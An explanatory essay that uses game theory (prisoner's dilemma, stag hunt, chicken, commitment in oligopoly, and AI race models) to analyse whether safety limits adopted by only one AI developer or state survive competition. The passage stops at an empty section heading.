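# Do self-imposed safety constraints survive competition when only one side adopts them?

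## The question and the game theory it needs

A one-sided safety constraint is a limit that one side in a contest accepts on its own conduct and its rival does not. Suppose two companies each have an AI model almost ready to sell. One finds a problem in testing and spends three more months on safety work. The other's model has much the same problem, but the company releases it on schedule. Companies do sometimes hold models back for safety reasons. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it would not release its GPT-6.1 Astra model because of safety shortfalls. A state that gives up a class of weapon while its enemy keeps building it is in a similar position to the company that delays.

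People commonly worry that a careful party will lose to a careless rival, and hope that the rival will relax too once it has less to fear. Either can happen. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, gives a fairly exact account of when each does. Most of the answer can be found in the simplest games, where each player chooses once between two actions without seeing the other's choice. Repeated meetings and finer gradations of speed add further effects.

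### Players, payoffs and best responses

A game has players, a set of actions open to each, and a payoff for each player in every possible outcome. The payoff is a number that ranks outcomes by how much the player wants them, counting everything the player cares about, including its fear of a disaster. A *best response* is an action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tests how AI models advise people in such games, defines action s as a best response to the other player's action t if r(s, t) ≥ r(s′, t) for every alternative s′, where r is the player's payoff. An action is *dominant* if it is a best response to everything the other player might do. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of actions that are best responses to each other, so neither player can gain by changing its action alone.

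A constraint can remove an action from the game, as when a company cannot release a product until the tests are finished. It can also leave the action available but attach a penalty to it, such as a fine or the resignation of key staff. Removal is the extreme case, equivalent to a penalty that no gain could outweigh. The examples below assume that the constraint is in force before anyone chooses and that the rival knows about it, because otherwise the rival could not react to it.

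### The prisoner's dilemma

Call the players A and B, and let each either hold back or race. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore dominant for A, and by symmetry for B. In the only Nash equilibrium, both race and get 1 each, although both would get 3 if they held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines it by the payoff ordering T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to race against a player who holds back, R is the reward for mutual restraint, P is the punishment for mutual racing, and S is the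 "sucker" payoff for holding back alone.

If A is bound to restraint, B gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back, so B races and A gets 0. Without the constraint, both would have raced and received 1 each. The constraint therefore lowers A's payoff by one point and raises B's by four. A's loss is measured from 1 rather than from the 3 of mutual restraint because B would have raced whether or not A was bound.

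A constraint that penalizes racing works a little differently. Suppose it lowers A's payoff from racing by k. If B races, A then gets 1 − k by racing and 0 by holding back. If k is less than 1, the penalty lowers A's payoff but doesn't stop A from racing, and B still gets 1. If k is more than 1, A holds back and gets 0, while B gets 5.

This suggests a precise meaning for "exploit". A rival exploits a constraint when its best response leaves the constrained player with less, and the rival with more, than each would have had if neither had accepted a limit. By this definition, B exploits A's constraint when racing is ruled out but not when k is one half, though A is worse off for its constraint in that case too. The philosopher Philip Pettit made a similar distinction between a free rider, who shares a benefit without contributing to it, and a "foul-dealer", who leaves the cooperators worse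 off than if nobody had cooperated. His main example of foul dealing is a lone holdout from general disarmament. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the ordinary two-player dilemma always allows foul dealing.

### The stag hunt and chicken

The same four numbers, dealt out in another order, give a very different result.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
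| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use this matrix for the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans in every cognitive domain. The game is a stag hunt, named after a fable in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Racing is no longer dominant, because each player does best by matching the other. If the other player shows restraint, restraint yields 5 and racing yields 3. If the other player races, racing yields 1 and restraint yields 0. The game therefore has two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and both players prefer mutual restraint.

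Doubt can keep the two sides from both holding back. If A thinks B will hold back with probability q, holding back is worth 5q to A and racing is worth 3q + (1 − q), so A should hold back only if q is above one third. If A is bound to hold back, B no longer has to guess. B gets 5 from holding back and 3 from racing, so it holds back too. The constraint that lowered A's payoff by one point in the prisoner's dilemma no longer lowers it, and raises it by four points if the two would otherwise have raced. But this depends on B believing the constraint is real. If B thinks the chance of that is less than one in three, B races and A gets 0.

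Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. If both sides race, each now gets its worst outcome.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each player does better by racing if the other holds back (a payoff of 5 rather than 3) and by holding back if the other races (1 rather than 0). If A commits to holding back, B races, so A gets 1 and B gets 5.

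Whether B has exploited A depends on what would have happened without the constraint, and chicken leaves that open because it has three equilibria. In one, A yields anyway, so the constraint changes nothing. In another, B yields, so the constraint loses A four points. In the third, each player randomises and holds back one time in three. Both then expect 5/3 points, and they collide four times in nine. Compared with this third equilibrium, the constraint lowers A's expected payoff by two thirds of a point but prevents a collision, which is the worst outcome.

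### Where the order of the payoffs comes from

The rival's best reply to restraint is therefore to race if T is greater than R and to hold back if R is greater than T. The sizes of the payoffs affect how much the constrained player loses and what players choose under uncertainty. Much of the disagreement about whether one side can hold back without losing too much is about which of T and R is greater.

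Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum move from one order to the other in three steps. They start with the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. They lower mutual racing to 1, because haste raises the risk of catastrophe. They lower racing alone to 3, because the winner may not gain decisive power over the loser. Then they raise mutual restraint to 5, because cooperation would reduce the risks further, perhaps including the risk of war. They warn against reading much into the numbers beyond their ranking. The final step matters most, since before it racing alone and mutual restraint are tied at 3. It is also the most debatable, because it credits mutual restraint with benefits of active cooperation, such as joint safety research, that two rivals would not automatically get by both slowing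 down.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, derive the order of the payoffs from a few quantities. Two countries compete to build AGI, and the first to succeed receives a prize w while the other receives a smaller prize l. At equal speed each has an even chance of coming first, but a country that keeps to a baseline pace while its rival accelerates comes first only with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, it creates a shared hazard that lowers each country's payoff by c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(w − l) > c, meaning the extra expected prize from accelerating alone exceeds the loss from the added danger. When c is larger, the game has the structure of a stag hunt.

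In an invented example, let w be 10, l be 2 and x be one quarter, so that accelerating alone gains 2 in expected prize. If c is 1, the payoffs are 7 for accelerating alone, 6 for mutual restraint, 5 for mutual acceleration and 3 for holding back alone, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If the estimate of the danger rises so that c is 3, with the technology and the prizes unchanged, the payoffs become 5, 6, 3 and 1 in the same order, and a rival that sees the other side hold back does best to hold back as well.

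Abraham and colleagues find a game of chicken only under conditions they consider unrealistic for AGI. But this follows largely from their assumption that one accelerating country creates as much danger as two, which they list among the things a later model might change. If c is set back to 1 and payoffs fall by a further 3 when both countries accelerate, mutual acceleration is worth 2, less than the 3 for holding back alone, and the game is chicken.

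Racing can also be the dominant strategy without creating a dilemma. In the experiment behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), unsafe development earns 2.4 in a round against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, while safe development earns 1 and 0.6. Two unsafe players therefore do better than two safe ones (P is greater than R), an ordering that game theorists call Deadlock, and even a perfectly enforced mutual limit would leave both worse off. These payoffs exclude the risk of disaster. When it is included, mutual safety has the higher total expected payoff once the maximum risk that unsafe play can build up over the whole race passes about 13 per cent.

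In real situations, it is seldom obvious how the players rank the possible outcomes. Cobben and colleagues associate races for capability with the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship with chicken, and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt. But when they had a language model sort 604 AI risks that involve strategic interaction, it matched each risk to an average of about three of six standard games. They had told the model to match generously, which explains some of the overlap. Still, calling a contest a prisoner's dilemma requires an argument that the players rank the outcomes that way.

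### Three senses of survival

Whether a constraint "survives" competition can mean three things. It is *kept* if the player still observes it. It is *viable* if the player that observes it stays competitive. It is *effective* if it lowers total risk.

One of these can easily hold without the others. If each of the two companies hurries its release, and each release has an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a serious accident, the chance of at least one accident is 19 per cent. Three months of extra work cut the careful company's risk to 2 per cent. If the rival carries on as before, the combined risk falls to about 12 per cent. The limit is then kept and effective, though it may not be viable if the company's customers leave in the meantime. If the rival instead sees an open market and cuts its own testing until its risk reaches 20 per cent, the combined risk rises to almost 22 per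 cent, which is higher than when both companies hurried, even though the careful company has kept its limit. And if the careful company gives up after six weeks to protect its sales, it may remain a strong competitor but without the constraint.

People often mistake arguments about one sense for arguments about another. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma in which a country's security equals its own AI capability minus a weighted measure of its opponent's. By that definition, a country that pauses while its opponent races on must lose security. That result concerns viability. The formula omits the danger of an accident, so it cannot settle whether the pause reduces total risk.

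The model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two. Two states choose whether to pause or to race towards superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, whose harm the model measures in multiples of the value of a safe win. If the states are equally matched, the winner gets everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology, pausing is the best response to a paused rival once the harm exceeds about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Pausing is the best response to a racing rival only once the harm exceeds about 8.9 times that value. Between those two values, each state does best by doing what its rival does, so the game is a stag hunt.

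The best responses change when one state is well ahead. Suppose the leader would win nine times in ten if both moved at the same pace, and a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. The leader's best response is then to pause whatever the laggard does, and the laggard's is to race. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion". The leader's pause needs no outside enforcement, because racing would make the leader worse off by its own reckoning. Compared with a race between the two, the probability of catastrophe falls from 15 to about 5 per cent, and the leader's chance of winning falls from 90 to about 67 per cent.

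## When limiting one's own options costs and when it pays

When a player gives up some of its actions, its rival can plan knowing the player won't use them. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, this can't improve the best result the player can guarantee. But when the two sides share some interests, the rival may respond in a way that benefits the player more than the lost options would have.

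### Zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, whatever A wins, B loses. A's guaranteed value, which game theorists call the maximin, is the highest payoff A can secure without knowing what B will do. In *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences*, Halpern, Heller and Winter (2023) write it as the maximum over A's strategies s of the minimum over B's strategies t of A's payoff u(s, t). A strategy here may be a random mixture of actions.

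The proof that a limit cannot raise this value takes two lines:

- For each strategy s, let g(s) be the lowest payoff to which B can hold A when A plays s.
- If S′ is a subset of S, every strategy in S′ is also in S, so the largest g(s) in S′ cannot exceed the largest g(s) in S.

Limiting one's own options can lower one's expected payoff, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose a win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. When both players have all three moves, each does best to play each move a third of the time, and A's expected payoff is 0. Now suppose A can't play scissors and B knows it. B then stops playing rock, because paper does better against both of A's remaining moves. If A plays rock with probability p, its expected payoff is −p against paper and p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 against scissors. A maximizes the lower of the two by making them equal, at p = 1/3, which gives it an expected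 payoff of −1/3.

A loses more if it adapts badly, for example by splitting its play evenly between rock and paper. B then plays paper every time, and A loses half a point a round on average. A loses because B adjusts to the limit. If B doesn't know about the limit and keeps mixing all three moves equally, A loses nothing, since every move earns 0 on average against that mixture.

Some limits do A no harm, even against a well-informed opponent. If the game had a fourth move that lost to everything, A could give it up and do just as well. More generally, A's guaranteed value stays the same as long as one of A's best strategies is still allowed.

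The two-line proof holds in any game, but the guaranteed value matters most in zero-sum games, because there B benefits from holding A down to it. Halpern and colleagues add a reason why a player in such a game cannot gain by binding itself. If A's commitment made A better off, B's reaction to it would have made B worse off, when B could have ignored the commitment and played as before.

### The direct effect and the rival's reply

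A rival with some interests in common with A will not always choose the action that hurts A most. To see what a limit does in that case, let player 1 choose an amount x1 and player 2 an amount x2. These could be outputs, prices or speeds of development. Player 1's payoff is U1(x1, x2). Suppose a limit holds x1 at k, and player 2 answers with its best response, BR2(k). Player 1 then gets U1(k, BR2(k)), and by the chain rule its payoff changes with k at the rate

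∂U1/∂x1 + (∂U1/∂x2) · BR2′(k).

The term ∂U1/∂x1 is the direct effect, which is what player 1 gains or loses by changing its own action while the rival's action stays fixed. The product is the reply effect, which is how much the rival's action affects player 1 multiplied by how much that action changes with k.

At the unconstrained equilibrium, player 1 has already chosen the best x1 given x2, so a very small limit on x1 has almost no direct effect on its payoff. Whether the limit helps or hurts player 1 therefore depends only on how the rival responds. The direct loss grows roughly with the square of the distance from equilibrium, so a limit that helps when it is mild may no longer help when it is strict.

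This assumes that player 1 was free to do a little more and chose not to. A player that is already at its maximum speed, and would go faster if it could, loses directly from even a slight slowdown. The derivative also requires actions that vary by degree, but the same split between direct and reply effects works for games with only two actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rival races whatever A does, so there is no reply effect and all of A's loss is direct. In the stag hunt, if both sides start out racing, A loses one point by holding back and then gains five when B follows.

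### Two firms that choose quantities

Suppose two firms sell the same product and have no costs. The price is 12 − Q, where Q is their combined output. Each firm's best response is to produce (12 − q)/2, where q is the other firm's output. In equilibrium, each firm produces 4, the price is 4, and each earns 16.

If firm 1 caps its output at 3, firm 2 expands to 4.5 and the price settles at 4.5. Firm 1 then earns 13.5 and firm 2 earns 20.25. Had firm 2 stayed at 4, firm 1 would have earned 15. The cap therefore costs firm 1 a profit of 1 directly and another 1.5 because firm 2 expands. With a cap of 3.9, the direct loss is only 0.01, while firm 2's expansion costs firm 1 about 0.2.

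Firm 2 therefore exploits the cap, but the cap may still reduce the total risk to the public. Firm 2 replaces only half of the unit that firm 1 gives up, so total risk falls if every unit sold is equally dangerous. Total risk rises if firm 2's units are more than twice as dangerous as firm 1's.

Firm 1 would do better if it could commit to a higher output. If it committed to producing 6, firm 2 would cut back to 3, and firm 1 would earn 18 while firm 2 earned 9.

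### Two firms that choose prices

Now suppose the products are similar but not identical, and each firm chooses its price. Firm i sells 12 − 2p_i + p_j units, where p_i is its own price and p_j is the other firm's. Firm i's best response is to charge (12 + p_j)/4, so both firms charge 4 and earn 32.

When firm 1 adopts a price floor of 4.5, firm 2 no longer has to price so low to keep its customers, so it raises its own price to 4.125. Firm 1 earns about 32.06, slightly more than before, and firm 2 earns about 34.03. A floor of 5 is too strict, because firm 1's profit falls to 31.25 even though firm 2 raises its price to 4.25.

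| Firm 1's limit | Firm 1's profit if firm 2 stood still | Firm 1's profit after the reply | Firm 2's profit after the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, quantities | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Output cap of 3 | 15 | 13.5 | 20.25 |
| No limit, prices | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Price floor of 4.5 | 31.5 | 32.06 | 34.03 |
| Price floor of 5 | 30 | 31.25 | 36.13 |

The best floor for firm 1 is about 4.29, and any floor above about 4.57 leaves it worse off than having no floor. The floor of 5 meets the definition of exploitation, but firm 1's loss comes entirely from setting the floor too high, and firm 2's reply reduced that loss.

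Even when the floor raises firm 1's profit, it raises firm 2's by more. Firm 1 should still accept the floor of 4.5 if it cares about its own profit. But if it cares only about its lead over firm 2, the game becomes zero-sum, with the difference between the two profits as its payoff, and the same floor puts it almost 2 points behind. Much of the case against one-sided restraint between great powers assumes relative payoffs like these.

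### Substitutes, complements and the four animals

The two examples differ in the direction of the rival's reply. *Multimarket Oligopoly* (Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, 1983) introduced the terms strategic substitutes and strategic complements for this difference. Actions are substitutes if more aggressive play by one firm lowers what the other would gain from a little more aggression of its own, and complements if it raises that gain. Extra output by firm 1 lowers the price firm 2 would get for an extra unit, so firm 2 wants to produce less, and quantities are substitutes. A price cut by firm 1 takes customers from firm 2 and makes a price cut more attractive to firm 2 as well, so prices are complements. In the notation above, BR2′ has the same sign as the cross-derivative ∂²U2/∂x1∂x2.

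Bulow and colleagues showed that when actions are complements, firms will deliberately underinvest in fixed costs, because a firm with a large new plant has a reason to compete hard, and its rivals will then compete hard too. Earlier work had concluded that firms build excess capacity, but it focused on a possible entrant's total profits, which determine whether the entrant comes in. How hard an established competitor fights depends instead on its marginal profits.

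Fudenberg and Tirole (1984), in *The Fat-Cat Effect, the Puppy-Dog Ploy, and the Lean and Hungry Look*, sorted such commitments by whether they make a firm tougher or softer and by how its rival responds.

| | Rival matches the firm's stance (complements) | Rival does the opposite (substitutes) |
|---|---|---|
| **Commitment makes the firm softer** | Fat cat: commit | Lean and hungry look: don't commit |
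| **Commitment makes the firm tougher** | Puppy dog: don't commit | Top dog: commit |

A teaching note, *The Fudenberg-Tirole Taxonomy*, applies the scheme to Philips's 1982 decision whether to build a compact disc plant in the United States, where Sony was a possible competitor. As a "top dog", Philips builds a big plant and Sony stays out. As a "puppy dog", it builds nothing so that Sony builds nothing either. As a "fat cat", it builds a small plant that doesn't alarm Sony. A firm with a "lean and hungry look" avoids any commitment that would make it soft, because its rival would respond by getting tough.

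Most safety limits make a player softer, at least in the sense that it releases less, later or more carefully. They belong in the top row of the table, where they can help the player if its rival responds with more restraint, but tend to hurt it if the rival responds by expanding. It may be hard to tell which column a real contest belongs in. The two pairs of firms above could be in the same industry and differ only in whether they compete on quantity or price.

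Halpern and colleagues found a related difference between one-sided and two-sided commitments. They study a mild form of commitment, in which a player decides to treat some range of payoffs as equally good and its opponent can see this. In games with substitutes, a player that benefits from committing alone treats its opponent worse than it otherwise would, so the commitment works as a threat. If both players commit, each treats the other better. Narrow self-interest therefore gives a player in these games little reason to adopt alone a limit that makes it treat its rival better, though it may have good reason to accept one together with its rival.

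Their illustration is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 11 and the other gets 0. If both players regard any score of 10 or more as equally good, neither gains by defecting when the other cooperates, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. If only one player sees scores this way, the other defects. The first player then defects too, since it still prefers 1 to 0, and ends up no worse off than if it had kept its ordinary preferences. A player that had given up defection altogether would get 0.

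### Schelling's house buyer

The economist Thomas Schelling made the best-known case for limiting one's own options in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), where he wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". The essay deals with bargains in which both sides prefer any price within some range to no deal, but each wants the end of the range that favours it.

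In Schelling's main example, a house is worth $20,000 to the only interested buyer, who would like to pay $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. Before the bet, paying $19,000 would have left the buyer $1,000 better off than walking away, but now it would leave the buyer $4,000 worse off. The seller can see this, and has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling gives similar examples from politics and labour relations, such as union leaders who stir up their members until the leaders could not accept a low wage offer even if they wanted to.

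The tactic has two main weaknesses. First, the buyer gives up flexibility for nothing unless the seller knows about the bet and believes the buyer cannot undo it. Similarly, in a model by Halpern and colleagues, a commitment loses its effects if opponents are very unlikely to observe it. Second, both sides may bind themselves at once, the buyer to paying at most $16,000 and the seller to accepting at least $19,000, which prevents a sale.

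A safety limit does not necessarily strengthen the player that accepts it. Schelling's buyer gains strength by giving up the option of conceding, which is a commitment to being tough in the taxonomy's terms. A company that promises not to release a model before it has finished testing gives up an aggressive option instead, so its rival has no reason to back down.

A safety limit resembles the buyer's bet more closely when the company is bargaining with someone other than its rival. Suppose a large customer wants a safeguard removed, and the company can show that its rules forbid this. The customer must then take the product with the safeguard or go without. The company loses this bargaining power if an unconstrained rival will supply the product without the safeguard, just as Schelling's buyer would have lost the house to anyone willing to pay $17,000.

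### Limits in games that unfold over time

In the games so far, each player has acted once. In a Markov game, play moves through a series of states, and the players' actions in each state determine their current rewards and the chances of reaching each state next. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2021), in *Stationary Markov Nash equilibria for nonzero-sum constrained ARAT Markov games*, describe a version in which each player i has an expected reward R_i and its own constraint, that its expected safety score C_i must stay at or above a level ρ_i.

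In a constrained Nash equilibrium, every player meets its own constraint, and no player can raise its reward by switching to another strategy that also meets that constraint. If one player's threshold ρ is so low that any strategy satisfies it, that player is in effect unconstrained, so the definition also covers one-sided limits.

If the safety score depends on what everybody does, a rival may be able to make a promise impossible to keep. Suppose a company promises to keep the expected number of accidents in its whole market at or below 0.10 a year. Its own products cause between 0 and 0.10, depending on how careful it is, and its rival's cause between 0 and 0.20. If the rival's products cause 0.15, the company breaks its promise even if it withdraws from the market. It could still keep a promise to hold expected accidents from its own products below 0.05 a year.

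Proofs that an equilibrium exists have to rule out promises that a rival can make impossible to keep. In *Nash equilibria for total expected reward absorbing Markov games* (2023), Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau do this with the Slater condition, which requires that each player have some strategy that puts its score strictly above the required level, whatever strategies the others use. The proof looks for a combination of strategies in which each is a best permitted reply to the rest, so every player must always have a permitted strategy. The score must be strictly above the required level because otherwise a tiny change in a rival's behaviour could suddenly eliminate most of a player's permitted strategies, and the proof does not work if that can happen. The theorem guarantees only that an equilibrium exists, and the constrained player may do badly in it.

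A rival can sometimes force a breach even when the limit concerns only the player's own safety. A car speeding towards a junction has not yet hit anything, but it may be unable to stop if another car pulls out. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) studies zero-sum games between a player with a safety constraint and an adversary without one. It defines a robust invariant set as the states from which the player can stay safe whatever the adversary does. From any state outside the set, the adversary can cause a violation, even if none has happened yet. The player therefore has to avoid some states that don't themselves break the limit, which leaves it fewer options than the written limit alone would. Under the paper's algorithm, a player inside the set pursues reward using only actions that keep it there. Outside the set, it ignores reward and tries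 to minimise the violation.

### A contest in which breaking the limit loses the game

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, tested safety limits on four-legged robots playing a touchdown game. Two robots start at opposite ends of a field 5.2 metres long and 3 metres wide, and each tries to reach the other's line first. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. In a collision, the robot closing faster on the other is at fault.

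The researchers first trained a safety filter against a simulated adversary that tried to make the robot fail. The filter corrected only unsafe movements. They then trained the robot to win with the filter on, and kept the same filter on in the real contest. For comparison, they trained robots with four standard methods that teach safety and winning together, for instance by subtracting points for each safety violation. They also tested those four methods with the filter added only after training.

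The main measure was exploitability, which is the gap between the value of the game and what a strategy earns against its most damaging opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who splits evenly between rock and paper has an exploitability of one half. The touchdown game is symmetrical, so its value is 0, and Wu and colleagues measured exploitability as the highest net win rate (wins minus losses, as a share of games) that any opponent in the tournament achieved. It was 0.11 for the robots trained with the filter and between 0.54 and 0.75 for the others. The robots trained with the filter also won 76.5 per cent of their games, compared with 56.0 per cent for the next best method, and committed no violations in 90 per cent of games.

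These robots had fewer movements available than their unfiltered opponents and still beat them. This doesn't contradict the two-line proof, which is about the best possible strategy. Training finds only a fairly good strategy, and the filter seems to have helped the search. Feints and sudden turns appeared earlier in training, probably because the robots didn't have to learn where the dangers were by falling over.

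A filter added after training helped much less. In the symmetrical game, it made the other robots safer by up to 22 percentage points but changed their win rates by no more than 7.4 points. In a second game, where one robot attacked and the other defended, it could do harm. For robots trained with the strongest standard method, which ended a training run at each violation, the filter cut the win rate from 68 to 46 per cent without making them safer. These robots kept attempting movements that the filter overrode. Similarly, a player who only drops scissors from its usual mixture loses more than one who works out a new mixture.

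Trials against a human opponent gave similar results, though with only ten attempts per method in each role. The robots trained with the filter succeeded in 70 per cent of attempts both as attackers and as defenders. One of the standard methods produced a defender that never violated its limit but did not stop the human in any attempt.

Wu and colleagues also proved that a perfect filter leaves a player with zero exploitability, but only when both players keep to safe strategies. Their tournament included reckless opponents without filters, so the figure of 0.11 is some evidence about cases the theorem doesn't cover. But it comes from a fixed pool of opponents, and an opponent trained specifically to beat the filtered robots might do better.

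The limit was no handicap here, mainly because the rules already penalised the moves it forbade. Suppose a risky lunge raises a robot's chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent if it stays upright, but makes it fall one time in five. Since a fall loses the game, a robot that lunges wins only 48 per cent of the time, and banning the lunge does it no harm. If it falls only one time in ten, it wins 54 per cent of the time and a ban lowers its chance of winning by 4 points, so even a perfect filter might be a slight disadvantage against an opponent that takes good gambles. If a fall only cancelled the benefit of the lunge, leaving the robot with its original 50 per cent, the lunge would be worth trying unless it always failed. A company whose accidents mostly harm other people is closer to this last case, so a safety limit takes away options that would have helped it win.

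## How a rival responds in models of a technology race

When a disaster would harm everyone, a player that takes risks to win bears only part of the harm. Economists and philosophers have built models of technology races around this fact. In most of them, going faster raises both a player's chance of winning a prize and the chance of a disaster that all the players may share.

If one player accepts a limit, its rival can win more easily. The rival has less need to cut corners and more to lose from a disaster. But the limit may also give a rival that had little hope of winning a real chance. The models differ on which effect is stronger, mainly because they make different assumptions about the prize, the danger, and who is ahead.

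### Skimping on safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI and is the usual starting point. Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is small, the teams differ little in capability, and a small sacrifice of safety can decide the race.

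Suppose no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. A team that lowers its safety s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. But it would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and those wins are now less safe, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so s = μ/(en), or full safety if that number is above 1. More teams and more enmity therefore both make the race more dangerous.

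The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 1:

| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

The race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and a leader that knows its rival is close gives up safety to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues found one case in which adding teams makes the race safer. If teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking for winning (a large μ), only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

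In all these results, every team is free to choose its safety level, but the same model can be used to work out how a rival would respond to a one-sided constraint. Take two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1 that know nothing about capabilities. Without a constraint, each chooses a safety level of 0.5. Now suppose team A commits to full safety. If team B takes d less safety than A, it wins with probability 1/2 + d − d²/2, and its AI works with probability 1 − d. B's payoff is the product of these probabilities, which is highest when d is about 0.18, so B raises its safety from 0.5 to 0.82. B then wins two times in three, and the chance of disaster falls from 50 to 12 per cent. A's payoff also rises, from 0.25 to 0.33, because its AI is always safe when it wins, which more than makes up for winning less often.

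A does much worse if μ is only 0.1. B still raises its safety from 0.05 to 0.91, and the chance of disaster falls from 95 to 9 per cent. But B now wins 99 per cent of the time, and A's already small payoff falls by about three quarters. So the limit is effective in both cases, but it is viable only when skill matters enough for a careful team to win.

### Several laboratories and one prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models laboratories that choose how fast to go, with their safety effort held fixed. Each lab n devotes a share x_n of its computing power to research on more capable AI. A higher share means that it reaches its goal, an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at an earlier date T(x_n). It also means a higher cumulative hazard H(x_n). With N labs, the payoff of lab n is

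exp(−[H(x_1) + … + H(x_N)]/N) · e^(−rT(x_n)) · (Πp_n + B).

The first factor is the probability that no lab causes a catastrophe, which would wipe out every lab's value. The second discounts the payoff for late arrival at a monthly rate r. In the last factor, B is the "enterprise value" that every lab keeps if there is no catastrophe, whether it wins or loses. Π is the commercial prize that only the winner gets, and p_n is lab n's chance of winning it. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ.

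If one lab slows down a little, the others' chances of winning go up, which changes what they gain from speed in two ways. An extra month of head start adds to a lab's chance of winning in proportion to p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. A lab whose chance rises from a quarter towards a half therefore gets more out of each month. But the lab also expects a larger payoff already, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe. Together, these make the proportional gain from speed vary with

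q(p) = Πp(1 − p)/(B + Πp).

This falls as p rises if Πp² > B(1 − 2p). When N equal labs are level, p is 1/N, and the condition becomes

Π/B > N(N − 2).

If the prize is large enough, the other labs respond to one lab's small restraint by slowing down, which means speed is a strategic complement. If the prize is smaller, they speed up.

| Number of labs | Π/B must be above | Prize as a share of the industry's total value must be above |
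|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 8 | 2/3 |
| 5 | 15 | 3/4 |

With two labs, any prize is enough to make a rival slow down, but with five labs that would each be worth $100 billion without the prize, the prize would have to exceed $1.5 trillion. A larger prize makes rivals more likely to slow down, but it also makes all the labs race faster to begin with, so it doesn't make the industry safer.

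The condition applies only to small changes from a level race. Gan's main example has three labs and a prize of 3B, which is exactly on the boundary, so the rivals don't react to a tiny restraint, but they slow down if the restraint is large. The example takes its main numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If all three labs put half their computing power into research, the race lasts 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. The next table compares restraint by one lab with a common rule that holds all three to the same share.

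| Research share of the restrained lab | Rivals' research share | Catastrophe risk, one lab restrained | Catastrophe risk, common rule | Fraction of the common rule's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

The lab achieves most of this reduction by itself. If it cut its research to 0.06 per cent and its rivals stayed at 50 per cent, the risk would fall from 75 to about 61 per cent. The rivals' slowdown lowers the risk by only about another 4 percentage points.

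The rivals also exploit the limit, even though they slow down. By the model's formulas, a lab that keeps to a limit of 0.06 per cent finishes about four years after the others, and its chance of winning falls from 33 to about 1 per cent. Its payoff falls by a fifth, while each rival's payoff doubles. With a limit of 10 per cent, the lab's chance of winning falls to 19 per cent, but the lower risk of catastrophe nearly makes up for that, and its payoff falls by only 1 or 2 per cent.

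### Why a common pledge unravels

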